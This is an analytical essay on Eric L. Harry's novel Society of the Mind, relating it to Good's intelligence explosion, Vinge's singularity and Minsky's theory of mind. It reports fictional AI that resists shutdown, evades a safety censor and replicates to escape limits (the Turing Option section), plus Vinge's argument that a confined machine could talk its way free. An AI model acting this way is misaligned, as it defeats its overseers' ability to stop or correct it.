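# Eric L. Harry's novel Society of the Mind (1996) and its superintelligent computer

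## The author, the story and its setting

*Society of the Mind* is a novel by Eric L. Harry, an American lawyer, about a superintelligent computer and the psychologist who has to examine it. HarperCollins published it in June 1996 with the subtitle *A Cyberthriller*. The computer belongs to Joseph Gray, a reclusive billionaire who lives on a private island among robots of his own making. The computer far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, and Gray's people taught it its skills instead of programming them step by step. When it starts to behave oddly, Gray treats it more like a patient than a broken machine and sends for the psychologist. Reviewers disagree on whether the computer is a menace. The title echoes *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky.

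Harry, born in 1958, comes from Mississippi. He studied Russian and economics at Vanderbilt University, where he also took degrees in law and business, and he studied in Moscow and Leningrad. According to Kensington Books, his later publisher, he began his career in private practice in Houston, negotiated mergers and acquisitions around the world, and became general counsel (chief lawyer) of a Fortune 500 company before helping to found an oil company. His first novel, *Arc Light* (1994), is about a third world war. Simon & Schuster's *Eric Harry* page summarises it as a North Korean invasion of the South that leads, through a string of errors, to a Russian nuclear attack on bases in the United States. Two later novels, *Protect and Defend* (1997) and *Invasion* (2000), returned to what SF Encyclopedia's *Harry, Eric L* entry calls the "Future War concerns" of the first, so *Society of the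 Mind* is the exception among his books of the 1990s.

Harry had no plan to become a novelist. Christian Sauvé, in *Society of the Mind, Eric L. Harry*, a review that draws on Harry's website and on e-mail with him, reports that Harry began *Arc Light* because he had a new printer and needed something to print. He wrote the first draft of *Society of the Mind* in six weeks, on the side, while working on his next techno-thriller. Techno-thrillers are suspense novels in which the danger comes from closely described, nearly plausible technology. Harry told Sauvé that he had considered marketing the book as straight science fiction but decided against it. Sauvé approved, writing that the gadgets belong to science fiction but that the book's attitude, that gadgets can and do kill people "whether we want it or not," is that of a techno-thriller.

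### The offer

In Harry (2021), Christel Wiemken's German translation, titled *Außer Kontrolle* ("Out of Control"), the first chapter begins with a mock dictionary entry for "neural network". A neural network is a web of linked processors, patterned on the nerve cells of an animal brain, that improves with experience. A messenger then hands a letter to Laura Aldridge, who teaches psychology at Harvard. (Some trade reviews print her name as "Aldrich".) The letter, which does not mention a computer, offers her a fee of a million dollars to work for Gray as a consultant for one week. A plane will be waiting at Boston's Logan Airport at ten that night.

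Laura reads it in front of a class that is waiting to watch an operation over the internet. A surgeon in Baltimore is controlling a robot arm in Los Angeles, where a nineteen-year-old with severe epilepsy lies awake with his brain exposed. The surgeon plans to cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, so that a seizure in one half cannot spread to the other. To find the right spot, he uses the arm to touch the surface of the brain with an electrical probe while the patient reports what he feels. One touch makes the patient hear a B-52s song as clearly as if it were playing inside his head. Another makes him experience the colour purple without any purple object. Then the probe brings up a memory he refuses to describe, and he screams for the surgeon to stop. The surgeon types a command, but the arm keeps pressing, and the patient is still screaming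 when the broadcast cuts to a test pattern. The scene is neat preparation by Harry, because the first machine in the book to hurt anybody has no mind and is only following its program, yet the person in charge cannot stop it.

Laura has reasons to take the money. She is thirty-four and about to lose a permanent post to a colleague, Paul Burns, who publishes steadily but has, in her view, no original ideas. The previous summer she gave a conference talk in Houston claiming that moods do not exist. She argued that what people call a mood is a different self taking control of the body. In her account, everyone has many of these selves, but we don't notice the changes because the selves are so alike, and doctors diagnose a disorder only in extreme cases. The talk was poorly received. Her friend Jonathan Sanders, who has the office next door, thinks it is some of the most original work the department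 has produced in years, but that she was mad to give it before the committee met. He jokes that with a million dollars she could find out whether a toaster feels shame when it burns the bread. The patient turns out to be the computer, though he and Laura both assume at first that it is Gray himself.

She looks Gray up at the library and gets 10,362 results. The articles, which she reads from newest to oldest, cover his career. In the early 1980s Gray analysed technology shares for the junk-bond financier Michael Milken, and *Business Week* gently mocked his "analog neural network", a program that answered "about four" when asked for two plus two. He left in 1984 after a disagreement over whether a computer could predict markets. He then put all his money, four million dollars, into a derelict chemical plant, converted it to make plastic for water pipes, and sold it to Monsanto in 1987 for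 700 million. That October he spent almost 200 million on put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so pay off when the market falls. The market crashed three days later, on a Thursday in the novel, though the real crash was on a Monday. Gray made six billion after tax and told government investigators that a neural network had predicted the crash.

By the time of the story, he has driven most of his competitors in high-definition television out of business, using more than a hundred satellites, many of them launched on surplus Russian nuclear missiles. When a congressional committee once asked him what his intentions were, he said, "To make money," and people in the room laughed. Laura finds the whole record dirty and decides several times to stop reading, but she keeps going.

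Gray's age also places the story in about 2000, since he was twenty-four in 1987 and is thirty-seven now. Sauvé gives the same date. The publisher's blurb on Fantastic Fiction gives 2003, but the novel's text is more reliable. Nothing in the plot seems to depend on the difference.

### The island

Laura takes the plane to Gray's island, which the blurb, Jonathan in the first chapter and Kirkus Reviews' *Society of the Mind* all place in the South Pacific. One online reader places it in South America, probably misremembering. The island is volcanic and covered in thick jungle. Gray launches rockets from it and keeps the computer below the level of the ocean floor. Elizabeth (2014) writes in *What's Elizabeth Reading?* that the arrival reminded her of *Beauty and the Beast*. One of the first machines Laura encounters is a driverless car, which terrifies her. At the manor she sees only two or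 three other people, and she doesn't see her host before an invitation to dinner arrives.

Gray's staff is small for an enterprise of that size. A Dutch reader's cast list on Goodreads' *Society of the Mind* page names five of them:

- Janet Baldwin, who runs the household
- Margaret Bickham, head of software
- Gregory Filatov, head of hardware
- Dorothy Holliday, whose field is epidemiology
- Franz Hoblenz, head of security

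Holliday, the computer project's epidemiologist, presumably deals with computer viruses, since the paperback's description attributes the machine's trouble to a "contagious virus".

Robots do most of the remaining work, including building other robots. They are known by model number, from the cars at the low end to the Model Eights at the top. Kirkus Reviews notes that the more advanced ones go through something like a childhood and an adolescence. Publishers Weekly's *Society of the Mind* (1996) review describes a virtual-reality chamber where a visitor wearing an "exoskeleton" suit can feel simulated heat and cold, flowers and rocks. A person inside the chamber can also operate the robots outside.

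It takes Laura some time to learn that her patient is the computer. According to Kirkus Reviews, she has to determine whether the machine has become sentient, meaning that it has experiences of its own, and whether it is depressed. The answer to both questions is yes. The computer has the personality of an unhappy adolescent girl named Gina, who believes that a presence she calls the Other is taking over her functions. Laura questions her at length, partly through a laptop she carries around the island.

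These conversations, and others with Gray and his staff, take up much of the novel. Sauvé estimates that two thirds of it comes before the shooting starts. Harry uses Laura's ignorance to justify the explanations. In August 1996, Musick (1996) recommended the book in *Society of the Mind*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of enthusiasts for advanced technology. Musick suggested it as an introduction to human-level AI, virtual reality and memetics (the study of how ideas spread by copying), because one character has to learn about all of them very quickly.

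Gray's motives are hard to discern. The publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's calls him a "genius-cum-madman", and Publishers Weekly leaves open whether he wants to rule, destroy or improve the world. Kirkus Reviews says he looks like a mad scientist but is really a lonely man who works too hard. He dodges Laura's questions for hundreds of pages, which one Goodreads reader interpreted as a test of whether she is fit to receive his ideas.

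She falls in love with him anyway. Neither knows that the computer has already picked them as a perfect match. Harry may have set this up in the first chapter, when Jonathan jokingly enters Laura's description in a dating program on the university network and thousands of strangers write to her.

### Robots, soldiers and an asteroid

The robots kill three people, according to the same Goodreads reader, who adds somewhat sarcastically that they did not mean to. Laura takes offence when Gray orders her to leave the island, and soon afterwards a Model Seven attacks the vehicle she is riding in. Elizabeth quotes a crash that is very likely part of this attack. A robot's legs flash past the windshield, the car tumbles through the air, and Laura comes to lying on her side.

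When the humans later arm themselves, Hoblenz hands Laura a machine pistol, and she says she does not want it. Gray insists that anyone who comes along must carry a weapon, and she explains that she wants a bigger one, a rifle. Elizabeth enjoyed this all the more because Laura had been the one opposing violence until then. A long stretch of what Sauvé calls "robotic wars" follows, in which people fight robots that have escaped control. A reader on LibraryThing's *Eric L. Harry* page says nearly all the action comes in roughly the last hundred pages.

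Meanwhile, the United Nations is hostile to the island and military forces threaten it, though none of the reviewers says whose forces they are. The conflict seems to be about an asteroid, but accounts of the plot differ. Publishers Weekly describes the characters as "preparing to divert a doomsday asteroid plummeting toward Earth", which makes Gray humanity's rescuer. Two Goodreads readers instead mention the asteroid's deceleration, and one adds that it slowed down just as Gray had said it would.

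The two versions could describe a single manoeuvre, since slowing an asteroid can make it miss the Earth by delaying it until the Earth has moved past the point where their paths cross. But they differ over whose asteroid it is. If Gray wanted only to turn away a natural disaster, he would have little need to brake the asteroid, and the world would have little cause to send soldiers against him. If he wanted to mine it, he would have to brake it to keep it near the Earth. The opening chapter supports the mining explanation. One of the articles Laura finds lists Gray's businesses, ending with the *exploitation* of space, which she at first misreads as "exploration". Kirkus Reviews also counts mining in space among the subjects the characters discuss.

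Gray is most likely bringing the asteroid in on purpose, and frightened people elsewhere probably see this as "doomsday". This is an inference, because the opening chapter shows only that he had a motive and never mentions the asteroid.

It would at least explain the ending. The asteroid slows as promised, and within a day world opinion turns in Gray's favour. The soldiers withdraw and the UN calms down. The next day, planes full of people come back to the island to play with the Model Eights. Two Goodreads readers, one writing in English and one in Dutch, found the speed of this reversal hard to believe. The English-language reader also complained that Harry never says what Gray told the world about the events on the island.

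Gray finally tells Laura his secret, a theory that knowledge spreads through history like a virus. Elizabeth felt that the book ended with a lecture. Sauvé was also dissatisfied with the ending, but he called the last few lines "a kicker" and did not reveal them.

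## Does the computer run out of control?

### Gina and the robots

Gray's machine is a neurocomputer, the novel's word for a computer built from neural networks. It learns by adjusting the links between its processors. According to Publishers Weekly, Gray's computer and robots were "patiently taught" their physical and mental skills.

According to the first chapter of the German edition, Gray was about twenty when he built a network for problems he called "fuzzy", in which a mass of loosely related variables might hide a pattern. It was no use as a calculator, and gave an answer of "about four". Gina is imprecise too. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in July 2025 that Gina reasons by heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick and usually right, and that by her own account she often makes mistakes. This complicates Laura's diagnosis, because an odd answer from Gina could be a symptom or just a bad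 guess.

Another Goodreads reader remembers the AI as "shyly inquisitive", which suits Gina's adolescent personality, but her secret matchmaking shows that she also acts without people's knowledge. The dating program in the first chapter was cruder. Jonathan entered "lost soul" as the kind of man Laura likes, and the program then gave her an insulting label. He protested that he had only entered the data and had not programmed it to draw conclusions. Gina's conclusion is kinder and, judging by Laura's feelings, at least half right, but nobody seems to have asked her for it.

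Kirkus Reviews describes Gina's fears of the Other as paranoid. The 2025 reader, though, treats the Other as something real that Gray could kill off, in which case Gina has good reason to be afraid. If Laura's theory that moods are other selves is right, asking whether Gina is depressed may be the same as asking whether something else is taking her over.

The robots also learn, and the most advanced ones have to grow up, so a powerful machine may be walking around the island before it has learned how easily people are hurt. When the Model Seven attacks, Laura is riding in a vehicle that the 2025 reader tentatively identifies as a Model Three. If that is right, the Model Seven is also attacking another machine. A Dutch reader on Goodreads liked how Harry sets the different versions side by side, because this shows how the neurocomputer developed.

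### Menace or patient

The book's marketing often presents the computer as a menace. The paperback blurb on Goodreads describes a supercomputer "gone berserk due to a contagious virus". The Dutch edition is called *Shutdown*. The German title means "Out of Control", and the blurb of the 2021 e-book includes the question of what happens when AI suddenly rises up against humanity. In that blurb, Gray's neurocomputer makes its first fatal errors, harmless-looking programs and machines become deadly, and Laura must stop the AI before it ruins the world.

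Blurbs are weak evidence about a plot. The German one opens with the claim that AI is already in readers' phones, which is a pitch to buyers in 2021. The English ones also differ from each other. PaperBackSwap lists what appears to be the same 672-page paperback with a blurb in which nothing goes berserk and the island hides a secret that will affect humanity's future.

But the menace has better support than the blurbs. Sauvé, who was not selling the book, also writes of "robots and computers gone crazy", though he adds that it does not happen in quite the stereotypical way. SF Encyclopedia summarises the book's idea as knowledge that copies itself like a virus, so that computers "may turn into AIs and rule the world". The entry describes this as a possibility, not an event in the story, and no reviewer describes Gina trying to rule anything.

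The computer, Gina, is dangerous even if she doesn't want to run out of control. Blackwell's synopsis calls her "all-powerful", but she often makes mistakes, and something else is taking over her functions. Robots on the same island have killed people, and the man who owns both them and Gina is reluctant to intervene. Anyone living there would be right to be afraid, however gentle Gina is in conversation.

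Kirkus Reviews took almost the opposite view, finding it refreshing that "the computer fails to run amok". On this reading, Gina is a patient. Much of the evidence is in her conversations with Laura, where she answers questions at length, admits her errors and complains about the intruder. A machine hiding a plot would have little reason to draw a psychologist's attention to a struggle inside itself. Gray's behaviour also supports this reading, since he already employs a head of hardware and a head of software but still pays a million dollars for a psychologist.

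This reading is weak because a patient can be dangerous. If the Other takes over enough of Gina's functions, her good intentions will not protect anyone. The Kirkus verdict also covers only the computer. The review praises the robots as speculation but never mentions that they attack people, which makes it easier to call the story peaceful.

### Gray's theory

Gray's own explanation comes from biology. Natural selection occurs when things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and the variants that copy best become more common. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out that ideas and habits do this too as they pass from mind to mind, and he named them memes. Gray's theory that knowledge behaves like a virus is a version of this idea. A piece of knowledge infects a mind, which passes it on to others, and some pieces spread further than others.

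A computer that learns from teachers can catch knowledge much as a pupil does. This seems to be the meaning of SF Encyclopedia's statement that the virus can turn computers into AIs. Gina would then be a new kind of host for something that has been spreading among humans throughout history. The paperback's blurb is too short to show whether its "contagious virus" is a garbled version of this theory, an ordinary computer virus, or the Other.

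According to the 2025 reader, Gray says on page 464 that he fears machines will fight each other to determine which is the fittest. Yet for much of the book he refuses to interfere, and he does not kill off the Other. Laura says this is because he does not want to upset the "natural balance" of the ecosystem.

The reader finds this contradictory because Gray claims to fear the contest but encourages it by letting the Other live. The reader also cannot see what is natural about the balance, since the robots are synthetic and were not on the island before Gray built them, which makes them more like an invasive species. The reader considers that Gray may be mad and that Harry may have meant him to seem so, but decides that the book does not convey this skilfully and that its vagueness leads people to look for a deeper meaning it does not supply.

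Gray can be defended against some of this. A person can fear a process and still think that meddling would make it worse. Careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and a botched attempt to kill the Other might likewise leave behind the parts that were best at hiding. The Other has also been taking over Gina's functions, so cutting it out could cripple her. And if Gina is conscious, the Other may be too, and destroying it would then be closer to killing than to repair. Gray may never make these arguments himself, but they fit what he does.

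The appeal to nature still fails. If human knowledge and the machines it produces are part of evolution, then so is Gray, and switching a machine off would be as natural as leaving it on. Selection also doesn't ensure that the winner will be good for people, since a strain of influenza can be very fit and still harm them.

The long build-up to this "big, dark secret" bored one reader on LibraryThing. The delay also helps explain why accounts of the novel differ so much. Until Gray explains why he does so little about the danger, readers have good reason to suspect the worst of him and his computer.

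### Who does the harm

Much of the disagreement about the computer comes from lumping it together with the robots, which do the killing. Publishers Weekly calls the robots "insurgent" and "rogue", which implies they have broken away from someone's control, but does not say whose.

Gina is the least likely culprit. No reviewer accuses her of ordering an attack, and it would be strange for her to send a Model Seven after the woman she has picked out for Gray. The Other is a more likely culprit, if the functions it has taken over include control of the robots. The robots could also go wrong by themselves, as badly raised animals do, because they have their own neural networks and go through their own adolescence. The accounts of the plot do not settle which explanation is right, and both could be.

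It is also uncertain whether the robots mean to kill. Only the 2025 reader addresses this directly, saying in an aside that they do not. The reader clearly thinks this is a poor excuse, but does seem to be reporting what the book says. The attack on Laura's vehicle is harder to explain as clumsiness, but the passage Elizabeth quotes describes the crash only from Laura's point of view and does not reveal what the robot intended.

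If the robots killed by accident, more teaching might correct them, just as children learn not to squeeze a kitten. If they killed on purpose, they have aims of their own, and more teaching might only make them better at killing. The three deaths look like accidents and the attack on Laura looks deliberate, so Gray probably has both problems.

Gray also has ways to stop the robots. The 2025 reader says the book shows ways to disable them temporarily, and cannot understand why people let them rampage instead. Operators can also control the robots through the virtual-reality equipment. Laura knows this well before page 471, where someone has to tell her again. Gray therefore cannot claim that his only choices were to destroy the robots or leave them alone. He could have shut them down temporarily, which would have spared them and perhaps saved lives.

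The defence of Gray's restraint towards the Other does not apply to the Model Sevens, because pausing one would injure nobody, while cutting out the Other might injure Gina. Gray's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with a principle of non-interference, since he ends up handing out guns for use against the robots. By then he has lost control of some of them, but the 2025 reader's account suggests that he could have controlled them earlier and chose not to.

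### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Writers on AI had worked out a more general argument about losing control decades before Harry's novel. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could presumably do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, about when Harry's novel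 is set.

Gina does not quite meet Good's definition. A machine better than any human at every kind of thinking would also be a better psychologist than Laura, and Gray would have no reason to send for her. Gina may be far ahead of people in most things, but she makes frequent mistakes and needs help to understand her own condition. Gray has still followed Good's advice about how to begin. Good thought that the designer of such a machine would need to know more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memory. Gray started by copying the brain's structure and later hired Laura for her knowledge of human thought.

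The accounts of the novel don't include the next step in Good's argument, in which machines design better machines. Robots build robots on Gray's island, but a factory can build machines without improving their design. The Model Eights are an advance on the Model Sevens, and the computer may have helped with that, but no reviewer describes Gina designing a cleverer computer or improving herself. Progress is also too slow for an intelligence explosion, since Gray's machines learn from patient teachers and the best robots have to grow up.

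Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took Good's argument further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and old ways of predicting the future stop working. He saw four routes to it: a computer that becomes aware, a large network that becomes aware along with its users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the events of Harry's story come slightly earlier than he expected.

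Gina fits the first route, as a computer that has woken up. Vinge expected this to surprise even the researchers, and Gray's need for outside help to establish that she is conscious suggests something similar. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to speed this up again, until progress became "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Gray, by contrast, expects machines to go on competing under natural selection, the slow process that Vinge thought intelligence was leaving behind.

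Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war or even art that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Gray's career in the novel illustrates this. When American regulators investigated his satellite television business, he said he would sell his systems in Europe and Japan if he could not get permission at home.

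Vinge thought that locking the machine up would not work either. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. Vinge also thought that building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines without such rules.

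Gray's computer, Gina, can talk to Laura by laptop almost anywhere Laura goes, even though the computer sits below the ocean floor on a remote island. Gina's matchmaking is the nearest thing in the story to Vinge's helpful advice. She has worked out something important about Gray and has not told him. There is no sign that she uses this knowledge to get free, but it shows that walls and seawater would be little protection against a machine that understands people this well, if it wanted something from them.

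Vinge distinguished between "weak superhumanity", a roughly human mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different and greater kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. Gina has moods and takes an interest in other people's love lives, so she seems closer to the weak kind. This may be why Laura can treat her, since a psychologist would have little to offer a mind unlike any human one. The Other could be stranger, but readers' accounts barely describe it.

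In the *Whole Earth Review* version of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes competition seem deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". Gray had the chance to build such a creature, but by leaving his machines to fight each other, he risks breeding into them what he says he fears.

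Vinge thought that human extinction was one possible outcome and that there might be worse ones. Harry's novel ends with visitors flying in to play with the Model Eights, and people still seem to be in charge. If this is a singularity, it is an unusually friendly one. Vinge did mention an idea that might make sense of Gray's patience with the Other, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he credited to Good and paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Someone who expects machines to overtake people therefore has a reason to be merciful to the machines while he still has the upper hand. Vinge found the rule wonderful, but he admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the merciful side would gain.

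## What the novel takes from Marvin Minsky's theory of mind

Gina's complaint that a rival is taking over parts of her from inside could almost come from *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986), the book whose title Harry adapted. In it, Minsky tried to explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none. He proposed that a mind consists of a great many small processes, which he called agents. Each agent does one simple thing that takes no thought, and intelligence comes from the way the agents work together.

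Minsky's theory grew out of his work on a robot in the late 1960s. He and his colleague Seymour Papert, at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, connected a computer to a mechanical hand and a television camera and tried to make it build with children's blocks. The job took several years and hundreds of small programs. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the two men found no single method was enough, even for a task that looked this easy. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera picture alone, and also needed to know which objects were likely to be there. This went against the usual view in the field. Singh quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" moving among its goals like an explorer crossing the countryside.

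### A tower of blocks

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agent named Builder is in charge, but it only switches on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block is still too much for one agent, so Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a spare block. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to take hold of it. Put uses Move again to carry the block to the top, and then Release to let go. The cycle repeats until End stops it. Many more agents work below these, down to the ones that control the muscles of the arm and fingers.

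Even this leaves out a lot. For example, Find must not pick a block that is already holding up the tower. Any adult would call that common sense, but somebody has to work it out when the builder is a robot.

The knowledge of how to build a tower is hard to locate among these parts. Find doesn't have it, and Builder on its own is little more than a few switches. Yet someone watching the whole group from outside would still say that it knows how to build. Minsky therefore calls a part an "agent" when it is considered by itself and an "agency" when it is considered together with everything its helpers accomplish. He compares this to a box that holds a mouse. No single board can keep the mouse in, but each blocks one direction, and six together block them all.

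Minsky also gives a warning that matters for Harry's novel. If any agent were intelligent, his theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside it. So whenever an agent has to do something complicated, he replaces it with a group of simpler ones.

### Quarrels with nobody in charge

Children also like to knock towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All of these belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

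Suppose the tower is now tall enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. The two agents are too simple to negotiate, so their conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks against its competitors. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play too, until Eat or Sleep takes control. Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. The agency that loses control can keep working out of sight, ready for a later opportunity, so a child in bed may go on building towers in its head. Wrecker may also knock the tower down as Play loses control, since that takes so little time.

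Minsky sees no need for a supreme agent to settle all this. He rejects the popular idea of a Self inside the head that watches the world on a screen and controls the body remotely. That Self would need a screen and a watcher inside its own head, and so on forever. He thinks people believe in a single Self largely because the belief is useful, since each person has only one body, needs to remember who knows which secret, and has to stick to long plans. Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him as saying in 2007 that parts of the brain can get some idea of what other parts are doing but "there's no place that knows everything".

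### More than a title?

Harry's title drops the opening "The" from Minsky's *The Society of Mind* and adds a "the" before "Mind". The difference may mean nothing. Publishers Weekly's 1992 review of *The Turing Option*, a novel Minsky co-wrote, also misnames his earlier book as "The Society of the Mind". Minsky himself called the theory "The Society of Minds" in an early paper that Singh quotes. If Harry added the word deliberately, it may be because "the mind" can mean one particular mind, which is what his story is about.

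Harry dedicates the German edition of the novel to his parents and does not mention Minsky there, in the mock dictionary entry, or in the opening scenes that follow it. The case that Harry drew on Minsky therefore depends on the title and on how closely the story resembles the theory.

One could argue that the title is just a label. Gray's computer is a neural network that learns from teachers, whereas Minsky's team wrote their robot's small programs by hand. The computer also has one name and one personality, so it seems closer to Newell's lone explorer than to Minsky's many agents.

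Both points are weaker than they look, because Minsky had no objection to neural networks as parts of a mind. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) wanted to combine them with programs that reason in symbols, and to have some networks supervise others. *Selfless Minds*, a chapter in an MIT Press book, also describes his theory as a middle way with room for both approaches.

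Minsky doubted that one big uniform network could do everything. He expected that if it had to learn several very different tasks, they would interfere with each other more as the network grew, because such networks are good at connecting things and bad at keeping them apart. His remedy was to put barriers, which he called insulation, between specialised parts so that they could develop separately. He was too pessimistic about size, since single large networks now handle a very wide range of tasks. But his argument could explain what is wrong with Gina, whose skills may have too little insulation between them, so that one body of learning is spoiling the rest.

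The same report helps to explain why Gray needs a psychologist. A neural network reaches its decisions by adding up many weighted numbers, and nobody can tell from a sum what each number contributed. Gray's heads of software and hardware could examine every part of the computer without finding out what is wrong with it, but Laura can at least ask it.

Gina has a single personality, but so do people, and Minsky still thinks people consist of agents. He remarks that people can seem most confused to others when they feel most unified.

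There is better evidence that the title describes the plot, some of it in the first chapter. Laura's theory that moods are other selves taking control of the body is close to Minsky's picture of agencies taking turns. In the first chapter, Jonathan teases her that her field is consciousness, personality "and other imaginary creations of animal brains". Minsky likewise calls the single Self a myth. For homework, Laura's students must imagine a purple cow in as much detail as they can, down to the hooves, then ask themselves whether they saw the purple or only thought it and, if they only thought it, what made the cow purple. The question is hard because people tend to assume that there is a screen in the head for the cow to appear on, an assumption Minsky attacks.

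Minsky mentions "scary tales" in which commands that seem to come from somewhere else enslave a person's mind, and Gina describes her trouble with the Other in nearly the same way.

The Other differs from Wrecker because Gina experiences it as a presence, and it may have a mind of its own. Wrecker has no mind, and nobody could fear it the way they fear a burglar. If the Other is a second person inside the machine, it is like the man inside the chess-playing machine, and the story does not explain how a mind could arise from mindless parts. Laura's theory has the same problem, because her selves are whole personalities. Jonathan mentions Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde when he sums up the theory for her. Robert Louis Stevenson's story is a century older than Minsky's book, and Harry could have got the idea of a rival self from it without reading Minsky.

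Minsky also considers inner rivalry normal, while Gina regards it as an invasion. In one of his examples, he is getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagines that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", is about to solve it first. His anger keeps him awake. Minsky asks why his work agency didn't simply switch off sleep. He answers that direct switches would be too dangerous. A species that could turn off hunger or pain would soon die out, and no one would survive a day if any agency "could seize and hold control over all the rest". He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections.

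Gray's computer has no such evolutionary history. A mind that people built in a few years might well lack safeguards that animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so an agency that took control could keep it. On this point, Minsky's theory suits the plot better than Harry may have realized. He seems to have adopted the idea of a divided mind whose parts compete for control, but left out Minsky's view that the parts are mindless.

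### *The Turing Option*

By the time Harry's book came out, Minsky had already put the theory into a thriller, *The Turing Option*, written with his old friend Harry Harrison, a science-fiction writer. According to Minsky (1992), Harrison liked *The Society of Mind* and thought a novel could bring its ideas to more people. Minsky replied that he lacked the talent to write one, so Harrison offered to draft the action while Minsky supplied the technical material. They gave their hero a serious brain injury, which let them explain the computational side of the theory through the repair of his brain and the psychology through the rebuilding of his childhood memories.

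In the plot summarized by Kirkus Reviews (1992), Brian Delaney has just made a breakthrough in AI in 2023 when thieves steal his research and shoot him in the head. A neurosurgeon, Erin Snaresbrook, grafts a computer into his brain. Brian then builds a new AI called Sven, escapes with it from the army's protection, tracks down the mastermind and reveals Sven's existence to the world. Brian is free at the end, but his link to the machine has made him steadily less human.

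Reviewers admired the ideas more than the story. Kirkus found the book clichéd and "thuddingly plotted" but thought it contained some of the best speculation about AI in fiction. Publishers Weekly was harsher, calling it a "murky, creaky thriller" and recommending it only to people who would enjoy "a lecture enlivened by a plot line".

The lecture was originally longer. Harrison and the editor cut two of Minsky's chapters because they slowed the story down. Minsky objected strongly at the time but later decided they had been right. The cut chapters best show what a machine built on his theory might be like, especially since, as Singh notes, few people have tried to build much of it. In them the robot is called Robin, and Brian builds it from agents, managers that direct the agents, and censors. *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides from the MIT Media Lab, defines a censor as something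 that blocks the states of mind that usually lead to a bad idea, so that the idea never comes up.

Nearly every repair makes things worse. Brian adds a manager to set priorities, and the manager gives itself top priority. He limits every manager to one per cent of the robot's time, so the manager makes ninety-nine copies of itself. Another part of the program then adds the goal of letting nothing interfere with a chess game, and the robot cuts Brian's arm when he reaches for the off switch. He installs a censor to prevent injuries. Robin gets round it by welding a metal plate over the switch and then wiring the switch to a high voltage, which the censor doesn't recognise as dangerous because the plate is in the way. Brian makes the censor cleverer, and Robin wrecks the laboratory to get rid of anything that could hurt anybody. Robin finally erases itself because it cannot prove that its files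 will never cause pain.

If Harry had followed the theory closely, the Other would probably look like Minsky's priority manager, which crowds out everything else in the machine and multiplies like a virus but has no personality and no wish to harm anyone. Brian can find the manager by reading a record of what the program did, whereas Gina can only report that something is there.

The two machines still need the same kind of help. Brian at first insists that nobody can send a machine to a psychiatrist, but then takes the problem to Snaresbrook, who suspects that the robot thinks too much before acting. Brian restores Robin, gives it copies of his own instincts, and then adds programs that let it improve itself. After a weekend that feels to Robin like fifty-five years, Brian understands perhaps a tenth of how it works. Minsky's drafts therefore already contained Harry's premise of a computer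 with a therapist, though readers of the published novel would not have seen these scenes.

Robin's last crisis also resembles Gina's. Robin has stopped learning because it fears that new goals could replace all its old ones and leave nothing of itself. Both machines are afraid of ceasing to be themselves, though Gina fears a rival and Robin fears its own progress. Robin's solution comes from Minsky's book, in which one purpose of the Self is to keep a person from changing too quickly. Robin proposes to install a conscience copied from Brian, with values that are very hard to alter, while Gray has no comparable plan for Gina.

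## How reviewers and readers judged the book

HarperCollins had high hopes for *Society of the Mind*. According to Publishers Weekly, it budgeted $60,000 for advertising and promotion, planned an author tour and released an audiobook at the same time as the hardcover. By June 1996, publishers in Britain, Japan, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had bought the rights.

The two main trade reviews agreed that technology was Harry's strength but disagreed on whether that was enough. Kirkus Reviews found the human story "blander than a Harlequin" (a mass-market romance) and gave the story one out of ten and the technology ten. Kirkus had given *The Turing Option* a similarly split verdict four years earlier. Publishers Weekly also thought the plot served mainly to explain technology, but called it "nevertheless compelling" and compared Harry to H. G. Wells and to Michael Crichton, the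 author of *Jurassic Park*. The audiobook service Nextory uses the comparison to sell a later Harry novel, about a plague, but omits the words "just this side of science fiction".

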